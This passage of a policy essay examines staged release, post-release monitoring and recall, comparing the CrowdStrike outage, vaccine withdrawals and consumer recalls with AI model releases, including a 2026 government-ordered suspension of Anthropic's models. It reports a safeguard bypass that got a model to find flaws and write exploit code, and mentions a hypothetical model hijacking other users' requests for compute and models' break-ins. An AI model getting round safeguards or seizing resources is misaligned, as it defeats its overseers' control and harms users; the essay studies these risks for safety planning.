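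The fault dated from February 2024, when a new version of the sensor added a feature to detect attacks that abuse the channels programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the mismatch went undetected for almost five months. In its tests, the company put a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The feature passed 12 automated test cases and a stress test. Four sets of instructions that used it then worked normally on customers' machines in March and April. The tests and this early use gave good evidence only about the first 20 fields.

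On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets of instructions, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A program that checks such updates before release passed it, because the program was written to expect 21 values from the sensor. The sensor supplied fewer, so when sensors tried to read the 21st value, they read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. In that time it could reach any Windows machine that was online and running a recent sensor. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

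Staging would have worked unusually well against this fault, which was immediate, obvious and common. Even if only one machine in ten had crashed, a first stage of 30 machines would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem. heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out that suppliers usually release such updates in phases, and also criticises CrowdStrike for reacting far too late. The second criticism seems harsh, because at the average rate of spread, more than a million machines would have received the faulty file even if CrowdStrike had responded within ten minutes.

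The withdrawal, which took 78 minutes, protected machines that had not yet received the update but did not repair the others. A computer that crashes every time it starts may not stay online long enough to download a corrected file. Some machines recovered after several restarts. For the rest, Microsoft's *KB5042421* told users to start the computer in safe mode, find the faulty file and delete it, which could require a recovery key on an encrypted machine. Somebody often had to do this at each computer in turn. During the repairs, criminals circulated a fake recovery manual that installed malicious software. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the company introduced automated repair methods on 22 July and that about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, after about ten days of repairs.

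CrowdStrike now releases these instructions in stages too. They go first to a small "canary" group, then to a series of larger groups called rings, with time after each to collect data. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and enter a safe mode. Customers can update their test machines before their critical ones, or keep a machine on a particular version of the instructions.

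Microsoft changed its rules for other security companies as well, and those in its partner programme must now release updates gradually, through rings, and monitor the results (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). It also announced a way to send repairs to computers that can't start, and began work on letting security products run outside the kernel.

Slower updates reduce security, because the machines in the last ring wait longer for protection against a new attack. But the stages can be short. An hour in a small ring would have exposed the July fault, although an hour is not long enough to reveal a vaccine's harms.

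### Widening by number and widening by trust

Each of CrowdStrike's rings extends a release to more machines of much the same kind. When the main danger is misuse, a supplier can instead start with users who have a good reason to want the product and are unlikely to abuse it, then admit others as its safeguards improve.

If the supplier is looking for accidental faults, the first users should be a random sample of the eventual ones. A supplier trying to prevent misuse instead leaves out the people most likely to cause trouble, so a year without incidents among 200 vetted companies is very weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could open an account. Trusted users can, however, use their early access to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

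Cost can restrict access too, though much less reliably. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible, because people may lack the equipment or skill to use what a developer has published. In early 2025, running Meta's largest open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, required at least $200,000 worth of processors. That price keeps out students but not rich criminals. The developer also cannot control when access widens, since smaller models trained to imitate a large one may run on a personal computer.

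### Restricted AI releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the group included 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

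Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, would join the project once they met Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners had already found over 10,000 serious flaws. However, Anthropic acknowledged that people could not verify and fix flaws as fast as the model found them, and attackers can still exploit unfixed flaws.

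In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built the much stronger safeguards that a general release would need. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, and researchers found a way around some of its safeguards within days. This suggests that the safeguards needed a stage longer than a week, though it doesn't prove that the release was a mistake.

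By late November the arrangement had become more regular. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two verification programmes open to applications, one for security teams and one for life scientists. The public can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

OpenAI also restricted some abilities instead of the whole model. It offered GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about computer attacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities in this area. OpenAI planned to extend access with looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

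### Who should choose the users

A company that chooses its own trusted users has a conflict of interest. Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon and Google, which have invested in it and sell it computing power. They also run systems that much of the world depends on, which was a good security reason to include them, but a rejected competitor could not easily tell whether security or commercial ties had decided the choice. The early programme was also very small, and attackers can turn to those it left out. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such tools, but it had admitted or invited only about 200 organisations by June.

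Governments can also choose badly when deciding who gets access. The June order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied even to Anthropic's employees. Nationality is a crude test of trust, because it excludes a careful security team in an allied country and admits an American criminal. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that the government had approved.

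Somebody has to choose who gets a dangerous tool, since giving it to everyone is also a choice. Published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the company would make it harder to favour friends. Anthropic's verification programmes improve on invitations because organisations can at least apply. A government may know things about an applicant that a company can't, but it should have to give its reasons to somebody with the security clearance to judge them.

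### Watching for harm after release

Once a product is in wide use, the cheapest way to find harm is to let people report it. Since 1990 the United States has collected reports of possible vaccine injuries from doctors, manufacturers and the public in a national database. Such a system covers everybody and can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for. By April 2021 the database had received six reports of a rare combination of blood clots and low platelet counts after about 6.8 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. The vaccine's trial in some 44,000 people, half of whom received a placebo, had almost no chance of detecting a risk of around one in a million.

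Six reports were enough because that combination almost never occurs by chance. For more common illnesses, investigators have to compare the reports with the background rate, which is how often the illness occurs anyway. Suppose a million people take a new medicine, and 20 of them would normally develop a certain illness in the following month. If 30 do, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce 30 or more cases only about 2% of the time. But if doctors report only a third of the cases, investigators receive ten reports, fewer than the 20 expected, and may conclude that the medicine is safe.

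Under-reporting is usually worse than that. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of side effects from medicines and found that the typical reporting system missed 94% of them. If r is the share of cases that people report, the number of users needed for a 95% chance of one report rises from 3/p to:

3 / (p × r)

If only 6% of cases are reported, detecting a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users takes 500,000 users instead of 30,000. For a product that gains 1,000 users a day, that means 500 days instead of 30, so under-reporting delays the response by more than 15 months. People report serious and unusual cases more readily than mild ones, so the delay should be shorter for the harms that matter most.

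Active monitoring avoids this problem because investigators do not wait for reports. They search the medical records of a defined group of people, count every case, and compare those who took the product with those who didn't. Researchers at a Californian health plan checked RotaShield this way. However, the records may cover only a small share of the population. If they cover 3%, a million people have to use the product before 30,000 of them appear in the data. Voluntary reports may therefore provide the first warning, which investigators can then check through active monitoring.

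If the supplier in a staged release chooses the first users at random from everyone who wants the product, those still waiting form a comparison group that can be used to estimate how often a harm occurs without the product. Without such a group, the harm from a chatbot would be very hard to measure. Roughly 25 in 100,000 adults develop a psychotic illness for the first time each year. At that rate, about 2,400 of 500 million users would become ill each week even if the chatbot had no effect. Newspaper stories about a few dozen of them aren't enough to determine whether an update made matters worse, but comparing users randomly assigned to the old and new versions might be.

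### Reporting duties for medicines and AI

Medicine has mandatory reporting as well as voluntary reporting. American drug and vaccine manufacturers that learn of a serious side effect not listed on the label must report it within 15 days. AI developers now have similar duties, but for a narrower range of events.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. The Act also has reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. However, the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

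California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office.

| Who must report | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| US makers of drugs and vaccines | Serious side effect not on the label | 15 days |
| AI developers under the EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
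| AI developers under the EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| AI developers under the EU code | A death | 10 days |
| AI developers under the EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Frontier AI developers in California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

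These deadlines all start when the company learns of the event, so they don't shorten the time it takes to detect it. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins about three months after the first one, and a 15-day deadline would have started only then.

California's definition also leaves gaps. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could probably have counted only as deception, if at all. Europe's five-day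 deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits that kind of event better.

Medicine's reporting system is better at finding patterns than the one under the AI laws. It collects thousands of reports that are unremarkable on their own and compares them with how many people took the drug. Under the AI laws, developers mostly have to report single, severe events, and regulators usually don't know how many people used a model for a given purpose. Developers may report a death that a chatbot clearly helped to cause, but they probably won't report a small rise in a common illness among its users.

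### Developers' own monitoring and its privacy cost

The supplier of a hosted model can directly observe how people use it. Solaiman and colleagues note that the supplier can also limit how fast people send requests and block users at any time, but that such monitoring raises concerns about surveillance, especially when customers enter confidential data.

Misuse can be hard to recognise in a single conversation because someone planning an attack may split the work into harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detection requires storing data long enough to connect activity across time and accounts. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days and stopped offering zero data retention, under which a supplier discards prompts and answers after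 processing them.

Regulated companies such as banks and hospitals may have legal reasons not to leave copies of their data with a supplier. In August, OpenAI announced a way to monitor its most advanced models for misuse without retaining customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning. Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

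Under Anthropic's scheme, customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while automated systems check it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that any alert goes to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads it. The scheme was due to start in phases from autumn 2026, and in the meantime Anthropic offered eligible customers the option of having it not retain their data.

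This trade-off is reasonable for a bank worried about a rogue employee, since the bank has every reason to investigate. It offers much less protection if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, or has nobody on duty to read the alerts. Even the original policy would not have helped with a harm discovered six weeks later, because the records would already have been deleted.

Developers' monitoring also misses what happens after a conversation ends. An AI company sees the request and has to guess whether anyone got hurt, while a drug regulator sees a sick patient and has to work out whether the drug was responsible. Combining evidence about requests with evidence about injuries would help, but it would mean linking people's private conversations to their medical or police records. Most users would rightly object to that unless the link was narrow and they had agreed to it.

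### When stages fail

Releasing a product in stages gives little protection against harm that takes many years to appear. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to try to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom had been teenagers when they fell ill. A stage long enough to catch this would have lasted about 20 years. The supplier of such a product has to look for earlier signs of harm, for example in animals, and keep records for tracing users decades later.

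A stage can also mislead if the first users differ from the later ones. Suppose a product harms one in 1,000 people with a certain condition and nobody else. If 2% of the first 30,000 users have the condition, the product will harm 0.6 of them on average, and there is a 55% chance that it will harm none. If the supplier then sells the product to a million people, 30% of whom have the condition, it will harm about 300.

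The dengue vaccine Dengvaxia protected people who had already had dengue, but it could make a later infection more severe in those who had not. The harm appeared only when a vaccinated child caught dengue, perhaps years later, and a trial that mixed the two groups could still show an overall benefit. In April 2016 the Philippines began a school vaccination campaign that reached more than 800,000 children. The manufacturer, Sanofi, announced the danger in November 2017, after further analysis of its trials. A slower campaign would have exposed fewer children, but identifying those at risk would have required testing their blood for past infection.

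Releasing a product in small stages offers no protection if the first copy is enough to start an uncontrolled release, as with Meta's leaked LLaMA model, the rabbit virus on Wardang Island or a gene drive designed to spread. Managers of such products can still learn in stages by testing a version that lacks the dangerous property, such as a hosted model or an organism that can't reproduce. Those tests can't show how the real version will spread, so its first release needs the same justification as a release to everyone.

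## Stopping and recalling a released product

Staged release and monitoring protect people only if somebody acts on a warning. This is hard because stopping a popular product costs money immediately, while whether it does harm may still be in dispute. A firm that waits for the first warning before deciding who can order a stop will take longer to respond.

Consumer goods recalls follow an old and fairly clear routine, which GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a review by the US Congress's auditors, describes in five stages. The regulator opens a case, judges the evidence, negotiates a plan with the firm, monitors the work and closes the case. It also grades the hazard, and the commissioners must vote on the firm's plan when the hazard gets the most severe grade, which means death or grievous injury is likely.

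AI developers had little provision for stopping or recalling a released model in September 2023, when *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapted the methods that companies use against computer break-ins. Its framework covers only hosted models and has four stages: preparing, monitoring, acting and recovering.

### Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

O'Brien and colleagues want one team to be responsible for the whole process, probably a security operations centre with staff on duty day and night. The written plan should name who decides, including when senior people can't be reached. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning to get more computing power. An automatic rule cuts off most users once 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. By five o'clock the staff on duty know something is badly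 wrong but not what caused it. With the chief executive asleep, the team leader shuts the model down without asking anyone.

The Andon cord in Toyota's factories lets any worker on the line halt production. Giving many people this power leads to mistaken stops. If 50 employees can each stop a product, and each does so wrongly once in 20 years, the firm should expect two or three mistaken stops a year. That is bearable if a mistaken stop lasts an hour. Many people should therefore be able to stop a dangerous product, but only a few should be able to restart it.

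How strong the evidence must be depends on the cost of stopping. A stop is worth ordering when:

chance that the warning is real × harm the stop would prevent > cost of the stop

If a day's shutdown costs $2 million and would prevent $500 million of harm, the firm should stop when the chance that the warning is real exceeds 0.4%. If switching off one feature would prevent the same harm for $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend acting on weak evidence when the response is mild, such as filtering some answers, but requiring stronger evidence before a shutdown. But a team that receives too many false alarms starts to ignore them, so the firm has to keep adjusting its alerts.

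The conditions should be specific enough for a tired person to apply. In one example from the framework, evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen leads to an emergency meeting about restricting the model to essential customers and moving everyone else to an older one.

### What to disable first, and whom to tell

A full shutdown is only one of the five kinds of restriction in the framework.

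| Restriction | Example | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block an account, or admit only approved customers | A few known people cause the harm |
| On frequency | Cap the number of requests an hour | The harm depends on volume, as with spam |
| On abilities | Filter answers, or remove web access | One feature causes the harm |
| On uses | Forbid use in running power stations | The model is unreliable but not dangerous elsewhere |
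| Shutdown | Take the model off the market | The cause is unknown, or narrower measures have failed |

The team should choose the narrowest restriction that it is confident will contain the harm. If nobody knows the cause, it is safer to start with a wide restriction and relax it later. In another of the framework's scenarios, a company considers keeping a model available to trusted customers while attackers are getting past its filters, but decides against it because the attackers could break into the trusted accounts. The team should also be careful with rollbacks, since the earlier version may have the same fault.

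Stopping a model can hurt people who rely on it. The supplier should agree a fallback in advance with customers for whom a sudden loss would be dangerous, such as emergency services, and warn them before stopping the model. The fallback might be an older model, conventional software or a person. The supplier should also tell the authorities and any competitors whose models may share the flaw. O'Brien and colleagues point out that contracts guaranteeing a minimum level of service can pressure a supplier to restore a dangerous model, so those contracts need an exception for emergencies.

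Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its scientific model Galactica after three days in 2022. These early withdrawals were comparatively easy because hardly anyone had built anything that depended on either product.

After switching off a hosted model, the supplier should have someone try to reach it from outside by every route and count the requests that still get through. The model may be available through the supplier's website, several cloud companies and other firms' software, sometimes under another name. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to check their own systems too, including any automatic settings that could send requests to a suspended model.

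Before the product returns, the supplier should identify the cause of the fault and test the repair against both the original fault and variations of it. Someone who did not make the repair should agree that it works, and the repaired version should go through staged release again. O'Brien and colleagues set an "extremely high bar" for returning any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and accept that some should never return.

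Developers have since adopted parts of this. Most of the company policies METR compared in 2025 set conditions for halting deployment, and OpenAI now sets time limits for pausing dangerous training. The largest test of a stop came in June 2026, when the US government in effect forced one on Anthropic.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, but gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told officials on Thursday evening that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

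Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday. The model had been shut off by 10 pm, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. The response delay, counted from launch, was therefore a little over three days, of which carrying out the order took less than five hours.

Anthropic and a senior White House official give different accounts of what happened earlier that Friday, both relayed in a critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*. Anthropic says a call at 1:30 pm gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. The official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

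Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that he was giving the order because he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that officials were reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access. This worry had some basis, because Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and safeguards were the main thing keeping the public from using that ability. One hole in the safeguards suggests that there may be others, and withdrawing the models would not retrieve an attack program that a spy had already saved.

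In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic objected that the bypass revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It warned that recalling models for such reasons would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

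Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company thought a bypass could be harmless. Its filters deliberately block many probably innocent requests to leave a margin around the dangerous ones. A minor bypass only gets requests in this margin past the filters. A narrow harmful bypass gives access to one dangerous ability, and a universal bypass gives access to a wide range of them. By the end of June, nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5. Amazon's technique had made the model identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that at least eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

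Anthropic ran those tests itself, but outsiders supported its view. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, wrote on LinkedIn that defenders use the technique. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic and the government were also on bad terms. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. One of Axios' sources thought this relationship, and what officials saw as a "lack of seriousness" about the release, may have mattered more than the security risk.

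Anthropic had the better argument about this bypass, based on the evidence made public. Its warning about the whole industry was weaker, because the company assumed that the only choices were a complete recall or none. The government could have asked Anthropic to block all cybersecurity work for a few days while experts examined the report, leaving the model available for other uses such as translating letters and planning lessons.

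Anthropic had cut off everyone because it could not tell foreign users from American ones in time. A list of approved customers, prepared in advance as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, might have kept some users connected, but it would not have helped them all. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion sued the government, claiming that the loss of Fable 5 did it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. A firm in a lawsuit has reason to exaggerate, but the complaint shows that a recall can do irreversible damage too. Some of the damage fell on defenders, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of allies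 abroad.

The models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Until 7 July, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and customers of the large cloud companies had to wait longer.

In the meantime Anthropic had added a filter against Amazon's technique. Fable 5 now passes a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extraordinarily strong. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to tell them quickly about serious bypasses.

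It also began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four questions:

- How much further does the bypass take an attacker than tools that are already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can other people find the technique?

Anthropic would act immediately on the most severe cases, and it set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The scale would have helped in June, because Amazon's bypass scores low on at least the first question. But the scale doesn't account for how many people have already used the technique or whether the damage could be repaired. It also doesn't specify who may order a stop when the company and the government give different scores.

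### Whether the government had the power

Anthropic obeyed the order, although its legal basis is doubtful. Lutnick relied on export controls, which normally restrict foreign sales of things such as weapons parts. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies this way.

The main difficulty, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that users of a hosted model receive only answers to their questions, never the weights or source code. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the department itself had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

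The government will probably reply that users can copy a model by training another on its answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software, which the rules exempt from this kind of control once it is finished, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out its source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should count for more. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence users from a few named countries, but applied the restriction to nearly all foreigners.

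Within a week, members of Congress raised the matter in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that at a July hearing, the official in charge of export controls confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and maintained that the law did not require them to. Withdrawing the controls removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the question, so a future government might issue a similar order and a company might refuse to comply.

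Governments can also restrict a release without issuing an order. CNA reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". An informal request is quick and avoids a lawsuit, but outsiders can't check the reasons for it.

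### A model withdrawn too late

On 15 April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models. About a day later they took the models down, explaining that they had accidentally missed a toxicity test that the company required before release. They promised to finish the test quickly and publish the models again.

Microsoft withdrew the model very quickly, but anyone who wanted it could still get it, because people had already downloaded the weights and some then uploaded them again under their own names. The licence was irrevocable, so Microsoft could not claim that the copies were illegal. News of the withdrawal may even have encouraged some people to save a copy.

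The researchers had missed a test rather than failed one, and nobody appears to have traced serious harm to the model. The mistake is worrying mainly because it was so ordinary. A publishing tool that blocked uploads of weights until someone had signed off every required test would have prevented it cheaply. With Fable 5, a supplier had 19 days after release to improve its safeguards. Microsoft could also finish its test after release, but the result could no longer affect the copies already made.

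### What share of a product recalls reach

Recalls of physical goods fall somewhere between the shutdown of Fable 5 and the withdrawal of WizardLM-2.

Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, reports a 65% completion rate across 865 consumer product cases that the US CPSC closed between the 2014 and 2016 fiscal years. That rate includes units that manufacturers, distributors and shops still had in stock. Among units that consumers already had, the rate was only about 6%, according to data the agency presented at the workshop.

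Both figures can be true. Suppose a firm recalls 100,000 heaters, of which 63,000 are still in warehouses and shops. It recovers all of those and 6% of the 37,000 in people's homes. Its completion rate is 65%, mostly from withdrawing unsold stock, but nearly 35,000 dangerous heaters are still in homes.

Children's products do somewhat better. In 2024 Kids In Danger, an American campaign group, found that firms had successfully recalled 22% of the affected children's products that consumers had. This figure is uncertain because American law lets manufacturers block the release of recall data. Only 36% of the reports the group received on recalls from 2022 contained enough information to analyse. The firms that blocked their data had received more incident reports before each recall and were recalling more units, so the missing cases may well differ from the rest.

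Car recalls do much better, since owners have to register their cars and mechanics see them regularly. The *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, covers vehicle recalls that reached their eighth quarterly report in 2025. After those eight quarters, many of the rates were between 70% and 95%, although some were below 20% and a few, mostly for very small recalls, were zero. NHTSA warns against comparing the rates, because they depend heavily on the age of the vehicles and shortages of parts. Owners can still get repairs after two years, so the final rates will be higher.

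Direct contact explains much of the difference in how well recalls work for different products. Williams reports that recalls in which the firm notifies owners directly have proved the most effective. But the firm must know who the owners are, and people rarely register products such as toasters. Workshop participants suggested letting customers register at the till or by sending a photograph of the product. The remedy offered also matters. Consumers told Kids In Danger that time and effort put them off, and they were less satisfied when the only remedy was a repair.

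### Why a low rate can hide a success

GAO criticises the regulator for relying only on completion rates, because people often throw away a cheap product instead of asking for a refund. The firm then counts the unit as missing, even though it can no longer hurt anyone.

Suppose a firm sold 100,000 heaters, and owners had discarded 40,000 of them before the recall. After seeing the notice, 30,000 people throw away their heater and another 6,000 claim a refund. The official completion rate is 6%, but the recall has removed 36,000 of the 60,000 heaters still in use, or 60%. The firm could find this out by surveying a few hundred buyers, which would cost much less than a second recall campaign.

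Completion rates can also overstate how much a recall reduces risk. A firm may count units as repaired when the repair doesn't work, or may reach careful owners who hardly used the product. Some participants at the workshop wanted to count injuries as well. Injury counts are a better measure of harm, but they may fall because the product is getting old, and a rare hazard may cause too few injuries to show a change.

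The regulator also has trouble finding out what firms have done. Firms must send it monthly progress reports, but GAO found that only 61% had sent more than three-quarters of theirs. The regulator did not track the missing reports centrally, and it did not consistently carry out more checks on recalls of the most dangerous products than on other recalls.

### These rates applied to a product that copies itself

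A recall of a product that copies itself ends the spread only if the completion rate, c, is above 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number. A recall with completion rate c can therefore control the spread only if R is below 1/(1 − c).

| Completion rate | Where that rate occurs | Largest R it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | American consumer goods in people's homes | 1.06 |
| 22% | Children's products in people's homes | 1.3 |
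| 65% | American consumer goods, including unsold stock | 2.9 |
| 95% | Some of the most successful vehicle recalls | 20 |

A recall that worked as well as those for toys could stop only a product that was barely spreading. Even the vehicle figure is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the recall reaches each copy before it multiplies, and garages took two years to reach those rates. That is enough time for 104 weekly doublings, so a product that doubled every week would run out of places to spread long before the recall was complete.

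If the true recall rate is higher than the official one, as with the heaters that owners threw away, the limit on R is also higher. A true rate of 60% could stop spread with an R of up to 2.5. But people throw away a heater because they don't want a fire. Owners who want a dangerous product will keep it, and people can't get rid of a copy they don't know they have.

### The polio vaccine withdrawal of 2016

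The only attempt so far to withdraw a self-copying product everywhere at the same time involved the oral polio vaccine, which contained weakened live viruses of three types. Nobody had found wild type 2 poliovirus since 1999, but the type 2 virus in the vaccine was still causing most outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio. By 2016, the type 2 part of the vaccine was mainly protecting children against viruses descended from the vaccine itself.

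In a carefully planned switch between 17 April and 1 May 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the old vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3. They had to switch together because a country that kept using the old vaccine would have spread type 2 virus to neighbours whose children were losing their immunity. Clinics were to destroy leftover doses, and monitors checked their refrigerators. Children were supposed to receive at least one injection of killed vaccine before the switch. The World Health Organization kept a stockpile of live type 2 vaccine to stop any later outbreaks, which planners expected to be few and to end fairly soon.

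Health workers could collect the vials but not the vaccine-derived virus that was already circulating. Sewage sampled in March 2016 in Maiduguri, north-eastern Nigeria, contained a vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus whose closest known relative dated from 2014. It had apparently spread undetected for well over a year. Only about one type 2 infection in 2,000 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before the first child is paralysed.

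The withdrawal also made the remaining virus spread more easily. Suppose that each infection would lead to 5 new ones if nobody were immune, and that 85% of people are immune when the vaccine stops. Each infection then leads to 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 new ones, and outbreaks die out. If newborns without immunity lower the immune share by four percentage points a year, it falls to 77% after two years. Each infection then leads to 5 × 0.23 = 1.15 new ones, so outbreaks grow even though the virus is no more infectious than before.

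The injections were meant to cover this gap, but manufacturers could not make enough, and tens of millions of children missed them. In any case, the injected killed vaccine protects a child from paralysis much better than it stops the child passing the virus on. When outbreaks began, health workers used live type 2 vaccine from the stockpile. This worked where campaigns were quick and reached nearly every child, but where they were late or patchy, the vaccine started new outbreaks among the children they had missed.

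Cases of paralysis from circulating vaccine-derived type 2 virus rose from two in 2016 to more than 1,000 in 2020. Planners had expected type 2 polio to disappear after the type 2 oral vaccine was withdrawn. In 2024 an evaluation for the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, which had organised the withdrawal, judged it a failure. The evaluators counted more than 3,300 paralysed children and over $1.8 billion spent on fighting the outbreaks. Not all of those cases were additional harm, since the old vaccine would also have paralysed some children each year.

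A better plan would have treated hidden circulation as likely and required more injections and stronger local campaigns before the withdrawal. It would also have set in advance a condition for reversing the withdrawal, such as a certain number of outbreaks after the first year. Since 2021 health workers have mostly used a redesigned type 2 vaccine whose virus is less likely to regain its strength. This has reduced the problem but not ended it, because even the redesigned virus can change if it circulates long enough among unprotected children.

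### Recall powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives authorities a clearer way to stop or recall a product than American export law does. The supplier of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. A national authority that finds a breach can order the supplier to do the same, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. However, the main duties for these systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

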